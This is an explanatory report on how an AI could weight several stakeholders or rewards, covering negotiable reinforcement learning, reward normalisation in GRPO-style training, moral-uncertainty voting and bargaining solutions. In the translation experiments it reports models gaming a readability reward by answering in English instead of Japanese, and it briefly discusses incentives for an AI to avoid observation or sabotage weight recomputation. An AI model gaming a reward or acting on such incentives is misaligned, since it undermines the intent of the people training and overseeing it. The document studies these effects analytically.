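Still, everyone can sometimes gain from an agreement to change the weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed this for people who hold different beliefs about the world.

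Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon divide a cake between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob puts the chances at 10% and 90%. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this agreement to an equal split, although one of them will get nothing.

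No fixed pair of weights gives them this result. If each person's weight is between a third and two thirds of the total, the robot splits the cake whatever colour it looks. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she always gets all of it, and if it is below a third, Bob does. Even if the robot breaks ties according to the colour, at least one of them expects less than 27.

Critch's theorem states what the robot has to do instead. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. The robot follows such a policy only if, for some starting weights, each person's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave to what the robot has observed:

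weight now ∝ starting weight × probability that this person gave to the observations.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, as if they had bet on the color and Alice had won. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

The proof treats the disagreement as a single uncertain fact. Suppose a hidden coin picks either Alice or Bob, and the world works as that person believes and their utility is the right one to maximise. The starting weights are the coin's probabilities. The best policy in this setup is also Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob, and the robot finds it by updating its beliefs about the coin with Bayes' rule. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) prove the result again in this form in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal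 Sequential Decision-Making*, and they also build a simple agent to observe how it settles such bets.

These changing weights don't cause the problems that renormalising does. In this construction, the robot pursues one objective throughout, and the changes in weight are part of how it pursues it, so it has no reason to avoid looking at the cake. In the 2020 paper's terms, the process is uninfluenceable, because the imaginary coin has already landed. Neither person expects to lose relative weight on average. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob's weight will fall to a ninth of hers and a 10% chance that it will rise to nine times hers, which averages out to equal weights. By contrast, when a menu grows as everyone predicted, both Carla and Dan can see in advance that renormalising will shift weight from her to him.

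If two people hold the same beliefs, they give the same probability to every observation, so under the theorem their relative weight stays constant, as in Harsanyi's sum. Carla and Dan agreed about the odds of having 10 units or 1,000, so learning which was true gave the AI no reason to change their weights. Changing them made both worse off on average.

Weights that shift by agreement can still become very unequal. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly predict whether a sensor will read high or low. Alice gives "high" a 60% chance each time and Bob gives it 50%. If it reads high in 300 of 500 cases, weights that started equal become about 24,000 to 1 in Alice's favour. Bob agreed to the rule because he expected it to favour him, but a modest forecasting error could leave him with almost no say, even on decisions unrelated to the sensor.

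The agreement also has to be binding. Once the cake looks red, Bob would gain by going back to equal weights, and if Alice had foreseen that he could, she would have had no reason to accept the bet. The bet has to start from a real disagreement, so Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If Bob had seen something relevant that Alice had not, she would do better to ask him than to bet against him. People might also misreport their beliefs or utilities to gain weight, which Critch leaves as an open problem.

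Finally, the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A robot that cares only about Alice is also Pareto optimal, since nobody can help Bob without taking something from her. Alice and Bob still need a normaliser, a bargain or some other method to set the starting weights before they can agree on how the weights will change.

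## Does the effect appear in systems trained on several rewards?

Developers of language models face a version of this problem whenever they train a model on several rewards at once. A *reward* is a number that a program or another model gives to an answer, for example for being correct, short or well formatted. Rewards come on different scales, so developers have to decide how to add them. Several methods published since 2025 divide each reward by how much it varies among the model's current answers. That variation changes as the model learns, so the weight of each reward changes too.

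### Training on groups of answers

Many of these methods build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier standard method trained a second model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. GRPO saves that cost by comparing answers with one another:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often between 4 and 16.
2. A reward function scores each answer.
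3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

With several rewards, the simplest approach is to add them up in step 2. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the groups are large and the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training.

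The paper's method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding them together. Both correlations then become 0.71, and doubling all of one reward's scores no longer has any effect. In the notation used for stakeholders, the normaliser is each reward's standard deviation over the answers the model currently tends to give. This is variance normalisation with a reference set that changes at every training step.

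The rewards have equal influence only if they don't overlap. If two of three rewards always agree, the general version of the theorem gives each of those two a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and the third only 0.45. A designer who adds a second measure of the same quality therefore doubles that quality's weight.

### Readable translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small open models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese was to read. GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's translations from before and after training.

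| Model | Preferred to the original after GRPO | Preferred to the original after MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 68.8% |

GRPO raised Llama's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese, which the readability formula scored highly. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 69% of Llama's outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 15% before training and 6% after MO-GRPO.

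Most of this benefit seems to come from having a sensible scale rather than from recomputing it. When the researchers added a penalty for writing in the wrong language, GRPO did nearly as well as MO-GRPO. They also measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on translations from 2021, and kept those values fixed. Neither reward crowded out the other, although recomputing the values for each group did slightly better. Fixed values can make training unstable, however, because other translation data have different statistics.

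Giving rewards equal influence can also keep either from improving much. In another experiment, one reward measured the quality of answers but tended to favour long ones, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 for quality and 0.42 for length. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result when both rewards matter, but it also means training achieved very little.

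### Separate normalisation at NVIDIA

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, arrived at the same division for a different reason. They worried that adding rewards before dividing discards information. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first answer earns neither reward. GRPO gives the second answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. GDPO then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch of questions, which keeps their size stable as designers add rewards.

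The GDPO paper tests the method on calling software tools, solving maths problems and writing code. AIME in the table is an American maths competition. The length limit is 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

| Task and model size | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | **32.8%** |
| | correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | **80.7%** |
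| AIME, 1.5 billion | accuracy | **29.8%** | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | **6.5%** |
| AIME, 7 billion | accuracy | **55.4%** | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | **0.2%** |
| CodeContests, 7 billion, three rewards | tests passed | 47.3% | **65.6%** | **65.6%** |
| | programs with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | **2.5%** |
| | answers over the limit | 83.0% | 19.3% | **15.8%** |

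The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs. In the maths experiments, the model earned nearly the full length reward in about the first 100 of 500 training steps under both methods, while correctness dropped at first. The model learned the easier objective first, although the two had equal weights.

Changing the assigned weights did little to fix this. Cutting the weight of the length reward to three quarters or half changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a cut to a quarter had a clear effect. As with Ana and Ben, a reward's weight in the sum is a poor guide to its influence on the result. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this change, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit.

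Normalising each reward separately doesn't always give the best results. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) add the rewards, then divide the total by a single number based on the correlations between them, so the rewards keep the relative weights their designers chose. They trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's at three sizes and 1.6 points higher at the fourth. CorrGRPO scored higher than both at every size, with a 4.2-point lead over GRPO at the largest. All seven rewards ran from 0 to 1 and had hand-picked weights, so GDPO had less of a scale problem to correct.

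A system can also multiply rewards instead of adding them. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each answer's quality score by its diversity score. They don't divide by the standard deviation, because they found that doing so amplifies noise. Because the scores are multiplied, rescaling either one changes every product by the same factor, as in Nash's bargaining solution. However, Nash multiplied different people's expected gains rather than two scores of the same answer.

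### When the model has almost mastered a reward

If a reward is pass-or-fail and the model passes with probability p, the normaliser, which is the reward's standard deviation, is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it makes one unit of reward count for 2 when p is 50%, about 3.3 when it is 90% and about 10 when it is 99%. Training normally causes such shifts by raising p. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that GRPO with a penalty for straying from the original model raises the success rate above where it started.

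So although greater capability widened the ranges, it doesn't always increase the standard deviation. As the model's pass rate rises from zero to half, the standard deviation grows and each unit of reward loses weight, as Ben's did when the hospital became possible. As the pass rate rises from half to nearly 100%, the standard deviation shrinks and each unit gains weight, much like the quick value in Armstrong's example, which gained weight because so little of it remained at stake.

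The reward's overall influence on the model still weakens as the probability of passing, p, approaches 0 or 1. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) calculates that the training signal from a pass-or-fail reward is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) after the division. Without the division, it would be proportional to p(1 − p), which falls proportionally faster.

That result uses the true value of p, but in practice p has to be estimated from a small group of samples. For example, *What to Edit Next* (2026) trains a system to suggest follow-up edits to images, and normalises five rewards separately over eight samples. If all eight get the same score on a reward, that reward contributes nothing. The next table shows the size of this effect, calculated for this report. "Pull" means how strongly, on average, the reward moves the model from failing answers towards passing ones, relative to its strength at a success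 rate of 50%.

| Success rate | What one unit counts for | Groups of eight with both passes and failures | Pull without division | Pull with division, very large groups | Pull with division, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 57% | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| 99% | 10 | 8% | 4% | 20% | 6% |

At a 99% success rate, dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies the relative pull by five in very large groups but only by about 1.4 in groups of eight. Most groups of eight contain no failures, and a group with one failure has a standard deviation of 0.33, so one unit of reward counts for at most about 3 after division.

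Some training programs discard the uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. If a program draws new groups until it has enough mixed ones, the average pull per group at a 99% success rate rises from 6% to about 70% of the pull at a 50% success rate. Discarding uniform groups looks like a way to save computing time, but it can also restore most of the influence of a nearly mastered reward.

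### Discounting what the model already does well

He, Bi and colleagues' *SAW* (2026) objected that GDPO gives a reward the model has nearly mastered the same share of the advantage as any other, even when the remaining variation in that reward is mostly noise. In their example, fluctuations of 0.05 in one reward become advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 produced by a real difference in another reward, and the ranking of two answers reverses.

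SAW multiplies each standardised reward by its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. If the standard deviation is similar across questions, it cancels out, so SAW in effect divides each reward by its average score. That average depends on where the scale's zero is, which is arbitrary in the original scores, so SAW measures each score from its lowest possible value. SAW raised GDPO's accuracy on tool calling from 33.8% to 34.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

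Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure directly how much room for improvement is left. Their method, SA-MRPO, standardises each reward as GDPO does, then replaces its assigned weight w with

w(1 − s)^γ.

Here s is the average reward in the batch, as a fraction of the distance from the lowest possible score to the highest, and γ sets the strength of the discount. With γ at 0, the method is the same as GDPO. For a pass-or-fail reward, s is the success rate, so one can calculate what a unit counts for when w is 1:

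| Success rate | γ = 0 (GDPO) | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A unit of a nearly mastered reward still gains weight when γ is 0.25, because the discount outweighs the division by the standard deviation only when γ is at least 0.5.

The discount can change whether training makes an answer more or less likely. Suppose an answer is above average on format and below average on correctness, and format raises its advantage 1.5 times as much as correctness lowers it. GDPO makes this answer more likely, but if the format reward averages 90% of its maximum and the correctness reward averages 40%, SA-MRPO makes it less likely for any γ above 0.23.

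In maths experiments with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME problems, from 11.5% to 16.5%. But each result came from a single training run. SA-MRPO also gave overlong answers more often in 10 of the 15, though the rate never exceeded 1.7%. On coding tasks, SA-MRPO passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, sometimes with more errors.

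Wang and colleagues also compared several methods over repeated runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. SA-MRPO averaged 49.9% accuracy, SAW 47.4% and GDPO 42.6%. Some of SA-MRPO's gain over GDPO may come from its longer answers, which averaged 856 tokens, compared with 487 for GDPO. SAW's answers were as long as SA-MRPO's. SA-MRPO's lead over SAW could be chance, because it had only two runs and their accuracy varied by about as much as the lead.

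The discount also relies on accurate scores. If a faulty scorer gives zero to some short answers, the length reward looks less mastered and gains weight, although the answers haven't changed. When 30% of the length rewards were corrupted in this way, SA-MRPO lost 2.1 to 2.7 points of correctness, while GDPO, which weights rewards equally, lost 5.9. A reward whose maximum is out of reach also never counts as fully mastered, so it keeps some of its weight even when the model can't improve on it.

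### How rewards differ from stakeholders

The argument for equal say applies to rewards only when they stand for people or groups with claims of their own. A formatting check, for example, has no claim to equal weight. Designers may also have good reasons to let one reward dominate, such as putting safety above style, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a poor choice in such cases.

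Another difference is that these weights determine how the next training step changes the model, while a stakeholder's effective weight helps to determine which policy is best overall. The finished model doesn't contain these weights or maximise a sum that uses them, but they can still affect where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for giving varied answers, and finds that dividing by the group's standard deviation shifts the mix of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19, depending on group size. Trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the paper's predictions.

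None of these experiments gave the model new options. It could in principle have written the same answers before training, and training changed how often it wrote them. The experiments are good evidence that a normaliser based on current behaviour changes during training, but they don't test what happens when the set of achievable policies grows.

### Voting between moral theories

An earlier experiment did add an option. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) trained simple agents that divided their confidence between utilitarianism and a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules. On a small grid, a runaway trolley is about to hit several people, and the agent can divert it to hit one bystander instead. The utilitarian theory counts all the harm, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes.

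The agent estimates how good each action is according to each theory, given its own future behaviour. It then calculates the variance of each theory's values across actions, averages that variance over the situations it encounters, and divides the values by its square root. The researchers called this variance voting. It is a broad rule, but its reference set depends on the agent's policy, which depends on the weights. The weights settled in the experiments, but the researchers also constructed a case in which the weights never settle.

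They then added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to the deontological theory. The agent never chose this action, but in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley, it now did nothing, because the new action had increased the standard deviation of utilitarian values far more than that of deontological ones. In a simplified version with one decision and five people on the track, utilitarianism prevails if the agent has more than 50% confidence in it, and adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 89%.

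Deleting doomsday from the list would work here, since both theories rank it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend this to more complex cases. They also tried Nash voting, which gives each theory an equal budget of votes to spend for or against actions and scales those votes by the agent's confidence in the theory. Adding doomsday didn't change the result, but the system was bad at compromise. In a version with a middle option, Nash voting almost always chose the option preferred by the theory the agent had more confidence in, while variance voting chose the middle option when confidence was fairly even. Ecoffet and Lehman also wondered whether a theory might create high-stakes situations to make its rival use up its votes.

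### Ranking policies against everything achievable

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) try to avoid units of utility. Each person scores a policy by the share of all achievable policies that are no better for them. To calculate this share, they represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy leads to each action in each situation. The points for all achievable policies fill a geometric shape, and a share of the policies is a share of that shape's volume.

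One of their rules, max-quantile, makes the lowest score as high as possible. Another adds up the scores, like the points in Arrow's club election. They prove that there is always a policy that gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are.

The test of the new rules used a simulated inspector who could check only one of five warehouses at a time, on behalf of five people who each cared about a different warehouse. Adding up the raw rewards produced very unequal results, with a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means perfect equality. Both new rules reduced it to about 0.02. But the raw rewards were on different scales, so the comparison doesn't show that ranking policies works better than adding normalised rewards.

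The scores depend on which policies are achievable, so new options can change the decision. The earlier example with options A, B and C shows how much when the AI gains D, which nobody wants and which is worth −9 to stakeholder 1. If every lottery over the options counts as a policy, an original calculation gives the following utilities:

| Rule | Stakeholders 1 and 2, before D | Stakeholders 1 and 2, after D |
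|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.84 |
| Max-quantile | 0.57 and 0.52 | 0.31 and 0.74 |

Neither rule uses D, but adding it moves both from the compromise, B, towards C, stakeholder 2's favourite. Under max-quantile, stakeholder 1's score rises from 55% to 93%, even though the chosen policy is worth little more than half as much to them as before. The score rises because D creates so many policies that are terrible for stakeholder 1 that almost any policy without D ranks near the top for them. The guarantee of 37% still holds, but policies that are much worse for stakeholder 1 can now meet it.

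## What could keep a shared objective stable?

People who ask for a stable shared objective might want any of four things:

1. **The old ranking holds.** If the library ranked above the park before the hospital became possible, it still does afterwards.
2. **Nobody loses.** When the menu grows, everyone ends up at least as well off as before.
3. **Units don't matter.** Doubling all of one person's utility numbers changes nothing.
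4. **Unused options don't matter.** Nobody can gain by adding an option that the AI will never choose.

The last demand covers only unused options, because it seems fine for Ben to gain from a hospital that the AI actually builds. It doesn't cover removing options because the second demand does. Anyone who would lose from an upgrade has a reason to prevent it.

As the bargaining examples showed, an efficient rule that treats people alike and depends only on the current menu can't meet both the second and third demands. A rule can also meet the first demand and fail the second. With a constant exchange rate between Ana's units and Ben's, the library still ranks above the park, but Ana drops from 6 to 2 when the hospital becomes available and is chosen.

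### Fixing the weights in advance

The simplest remedy is to compute the normalisers once, on a stated date, and keep them. The ranking of the old options then stays the same, and unused options have no effect. The AI also has no reason to sabotage a later recomputation, because there won't be one. People can still lose when the AI gains options, as Ana does when the hospital becomes one.

The main objection is that the outcome depends too much on the date chosen. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units to divide between Carla, whose utility is linear, and Dan, whose utility is logarithmic. Dan gets 3 units if the weights were frozen when the AI had 10 units to divide, and all 1,000 if they were computed for 10,000 units. A future date also gives people time to prepare, so Ana could have the AI learn to build the incinerator the day before. A past date prevents this, but Dan will notice that an earlier,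 smaller menu favours Carla.

Expected normalisers average each person's range over all the menus that might come up. This avoids relying on a single date but requires a forecast, and a 1% chance of a million units was enough to give Dan everything when only 1,000 turned up.

One possible fix is to average the effective weights instead of the normalisers. In an original calculation with a 99% chance of having 1,000 units and a 1% chance of having a million, Dan gets 14% of the 1,000, almost exactly what he would get if the million were impossible. But this method makes the result sensitive to very small menus. If the 1% chance is of having only one unit, Dan's share of the 1,000 falls to 1.3%, whereas averaging the normalisers would leave it at 14%. The designers can choose whether unlikely large menus or unlikely small ones affect the result more, but they still need to forecast how likely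 each menu is.

### The value of a dollar

Another way to fix the weights is to make an extra dollar equally valuable to everyone. A commenter suggested this in the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, but saw that it gives a huge weight to any theory in which dollars hardly matter. The commenter therefore proposed using a broad basket of resources instead, such as a small share of everything the agent owns.

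Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar reflects only the local shape of a utility function, so two very similar functions can get very different weights. The commenter replied that most real decisions are about small changes. Returns to money also generally diminish, so the value of the next dollar is related to what larger sums are worth.

The more serious problem is the spiral the commenter noticed, in which a theory with diminishing returns loses weight as it receives less. The proposal had seemed attractive because the commenter first assumed the reverse. For example, suppose Carla and Dan have 5 units each. One more unit would add 1 to Carla's utility and 1/6 to Dan's, so the rule gives Dan's utility six times the weight of Carla's. With those weights, the best division of the 10 units is 5 each. Any other starting division would also be best under the weights it produced,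 as long as both had some of the resource.

This balance is unstable if the assigned weights differ even slightly. Suppose Dan's assigned weight is 10% lower than Carla's, and the designers recompute the value of a unit after each round of division. Dan's holding falls from 5 units to 4.4, then to 3.9, and reaches zero after 18 rounds. If his assigned weight were 10% higher instead, Carla would have nothing after 7 rounds.

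The commenter still thought the approach made sense for learning what a person values, but not for moral uncertainty. Correcting the sign leads towards Nash's bargaining solution, where a person's weight falls as their gain over the baseline rises.

Computing the value of a unit only once prevents the spiral. But if the designers compute it when Carla and Dan have 5 units each, Dan will still have only 5 when there are 1,000. The result also depends on what goes into the basket, just as the comparison between a loaf and two coins depended on which good served as money.

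### Bargaining in stages

Stakeholders could instead bargain again after each upgrade, with their last agreement as the new disagreement point (the outcome if bargaining fails). Nobody can then end up worse off than under their last agreement, provided the AI can still carry it out.

In the vacant lot example, Nash's solution first selects the library, which is worth 6 to Ana and 5 to Ben. When the hospital becomes possible, they bargain again with the library as the fallback, and settle on a lottery with a 31% chance of the hospital and a 69% chance of the park. The lottery is worth 7.5 to Ana and 12.5 to Ben. If they had bargained only once, after the hospital became possible, Ana would have got 5 and Ben 25.

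Bargaining in stages therefore protects everyone from loss without needing a common unit. It can do this because the outcome depends on the order in which options arrived as well as on the options now available. This dependence on order also has drawbacks. If the clinic, Ben's favourite, had been the first building the AI could make, Ben would have started with 10 and Ana with 0. Ben could then have vetoed the library and the park when they became possible, although Nash's solution would have chosen the library if all three had arrived together.

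The number of stages matters too. In the following original calculations, Carla and Dan always use Nash's solution and end up dividing 1,000 units.

| Sizes at which they bargain | Carla's units | Dan's units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 837 | 163 |
| 10, then 1,000 | 795 | 205 |
| 10, then 100, then 1,000 | 711 | 289 |
| after every tiny increase | 500 | 500 |

Dan does better with more stages, so he will ask to renegotiate after every small upgrade, while Carla will prefer to wait. Dan's share settles at about 28% if the resource keeps growing tenfold between negotiations, and at about 42% if it doubles each time. If they bargain only once, his share keeps shrinking as the total grows.

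The last row follows from a theorem in *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004). The paper shows that when people bargain over a continuously growing menu, Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's lead to the same path as the stages become very short. When the menu grows only a little, the new part of the frontier is almost a straight line. On a straight frontier, any efficient and symmetric solution that doesn't depend on the units used to measure gains gives each person half of the most they could gain if the other gained nothing. Carla and Dan therefore each get half of each new unit.

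This path doesn't depend on how quickly anyone's returns diminish. O'Neill and colleagues prove that replacing a person's utility function with any other that ranks outcomes in the same order leaves the agreements unchanged. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no efficient and symmetric solution to ordinary two-person bargaining has this property. But the path leaves out information people may consider important, such as how much more Carla gains than Dan from having a very large amount.

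### Making the path irrelevant

Kalai asked in 1977 which solutions give the same final result however people divide the bargaining into stages. This condition, called *step-by-step negotiation*, requires the outcome to stay the same if people first solve a smaller problem contained in the full one, then bargain over the rest from that agreement. Together with some weaker axioms, it leads to the proportional solutions, which divide gains in a ratio fixed in advance.

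These solutions pass because they keep the ratio of people's gains constant. If Carla gains 5 units of utility for every one that Dan gains at each stage, their total gains have the same ratio. Nash's solution instead adjusts the exchange rate to each new frontier, so an early agreement affects the later ones.

This creates a problem if people want some protection while they wait to learn what the AI can do. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, imagines people who know some options are available but are unsure about others. They could sign an interim agreement that leaves everyone better off if the talks collapse. But someone may refuse to sign if the agreement would also affect the final bargain. Under Nash's solution, Carla would end up with 41 fewer units out of 1,000 because she had agreed how to divide the first 10.

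Rachmilevitch proves that, given three mild axioms, only the proportional solutions ensure that people can always find an interim improvement that leaves the final result unchanged. People don't need to agree on how likely the extra options are.

But choosing the ratio requires a common unit, and when one person's returns diminish quickly, the results can be as extreme as Dan's 97% of 1,000 units. Anyone who wants to avoid path dependence altogether has to accept something like this or give up one of Kalai's other axioms.

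### Dividing the resources instead

One could avoid a shared objective for most decisions by giving each stakeholder some of the AI's resources and letting them trade. If Carla and Dan each get 500 units, nobody has to compare their utilities. Each gets more whenever the resources grow, as long as neither uses new abilities to harm the other.

If there is only one resource, people have nothing to trade. Trade helps most when people want different things. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay, describes a case where most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society and a small minority are total utilitarians. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got every other reachable galaxy, each group would have nearly everything it wanted. The essay also describes how the same resources could serve two views at once. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who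 care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

A forum essay from the same year, *Stratified Utopia*, gives a numerical example. One set of values places 100 times as much weight on all nearby resources as on all distant ones, and another has the reverse priorities. If each starts with half of everything, each scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the first instead gets everything nearby and the second gets everything distant, each scores 100. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions both select this division.

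The essay concedes that giving one side 99% of the stars seems unfair, but argues that counting stars is a poor way to measure value. It gives the overall arrangement only about a 5% chance of happening, partly because people's values may change and agreements may not last. One commenter objected that some people's ideals are terrible for others. For example, someone who sees wild nature as a mass of suffering can't easily compromise with someone who would hate to live in a world managed by AI. The author replied that most conflicts are less direct, but acknowledged that two religions may want the same holy site.

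Swapping also works poorly if everyone's utility rises linearly with the same resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends that people in this position jointly fund things they all value. Suppose Carla and another person with linear utility have 500 units of resources each. Each gains 1 utility per unit spent on their own private project and 0.6 per unit that either of them spends on a shared one. If they act separately, each funds their private project and gets 500, but if they agree to put everything into the shared project, each gets 600.

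In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss proposals to divide resources in space equally among all people or to own them in common. They object that very small holdings make deals expensive and let individual owners block projects, while common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well. They prefer medium-sized private holdings, even if whoever arrives first claims them, because trade can later move resources to the people who value them most. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but their companies don't dominate those markets today.

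This is a good argument about how productively people will use resources, but a weaker one about whose values will count. A market measures how much people value something by what they will pay, and someone who starts with nothing can't pay anything. Goldstein and Salib accept that wealth and welfare can diverge, and rely on democratic governments to redistribute wealth.

Equal shares may not stay equal, either. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) cites Russia, which gave its citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Limiting how much people can sell would help, but would also prevent some useful trades.

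Some decisions can't be divided. With only one vacant lot, Ana and Ben would need equal chances of deciding what to build, with the freedom to make a deal before the draw. Without the hospital, a fair draw between the park and the clinic is worth 5 to each. Both would prefer a lottery that almost always picks the library, and Nash's solution starting from the fair draw gives Ana 5.5 and Ben 5.4. If the hospital is possible, the draw is between the park and the hospital, which gives Ana 6 and Ben 20. But if the new option is instead the arena, which is worth 0 to Ana, she gets only 5, less than the 5.5 she had before, so shares don't always protect people from losing when options are added.

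### Comparing the arrangements

The next table shows how Carla and Dan would fare with 1,000 units. Each figure is a fraction of the utility the person would get from having everything.

| Arrangement | Carla (linear) | Dan (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen at 10 units | 0.997 | 0.21 |
| Value of a unit fixed when each had 5 | 0.995 | 0.26 |
| Expected normalisers, 10 or 1,000 units equally likely | 0.89 | 0.68 |
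| Weights renormalised at 1,000 units | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Nash, in one step | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Nash, in stages from 10 units | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Equal resource shares | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Proportional, with Dan getting 32% of the first 10 units | 0.03 | 0.995 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises these fractions by design, so they make it look especially fair. Someone who measured fairness in units of the resource would choose equal shares, and someone who wanted a constant exchange rate between utilities might choose frozen weights. The four rows from renormalising to Kalai–Smorodinsky give fairly similar results, so the choice among those rules matters much less here than the choice between them and the rules at either end.

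The arrangements also differ in which of the four demands they meet:

| Arrangement | Old ranking holds | Nobody loses | Units don't matter | Unused options don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | yes | no | yes, but the date does | yes, after that date |
| Expected normalisers | yes | no | yes, but the forecast does | yes |
| Value of a unit, fixed once | yes | no | yes, but the choice of good does | yes |
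| Renormalised weights | no | no | yes | no |
| Nash, in one step | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Nash, in stages | the agreed option stays ahead | yes | yes | yes, but timing matters |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | no | no | yes | no |
| Equal shares with trade | there is no shared ranking | usually | yes | yes |
| Proportional | yes | yes | no | yes |

The last column assumes that nobody can use a new option as a threat, the way stakeholder 2 could use option D. Threats are possible even when everyone gets an equal share, since people might pay their neighbours not to do something harmful. Forethought suggests restricting what people may do with the resources they receive, for example by forbidding them to build weapons.

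Bargaining in stages does best in this table, but only because none of the four demands requires the outcome to be independent of the path. For a system that improves in many small steps, the schedule of negotiations could affect the outcome more than the bargaining formula does. Designers who choose this arrangement would have to fix the schedule before anyone knows whom it will favour.

### Leaving most of the decision for later

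The commenter who proposed the dollar also suggested postponing most of the problem. An agent torn between two theories could give each half of its resources now and leave most of the negotiation until people understand aggregation better. The commenter therefore thought we should judge rules by how well they work in the meantime rather than by their elegance.

However, waiting can rule out agreements that are possible only while people are uncertain. Suppose Carla and Dan will share either 10 units or 1,000, with equal probability, and each will get half. They could agree that Carla gives Dan her 5 units if there are 10, and Dan gives her 100 of his if there are 1,000. Carla's average rises from 252.5 units to 300, and Dan's average utility rises from 4.00 to 4.20. Once they know how many units there are, whoever would have to give some away will refuse.

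Forethought makes the same point about two great powers that each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both have logarithmic utility, each values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would do better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. The benefit of a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead. Once that side has more than about a 92% chance of winning, it will reject an equal split.

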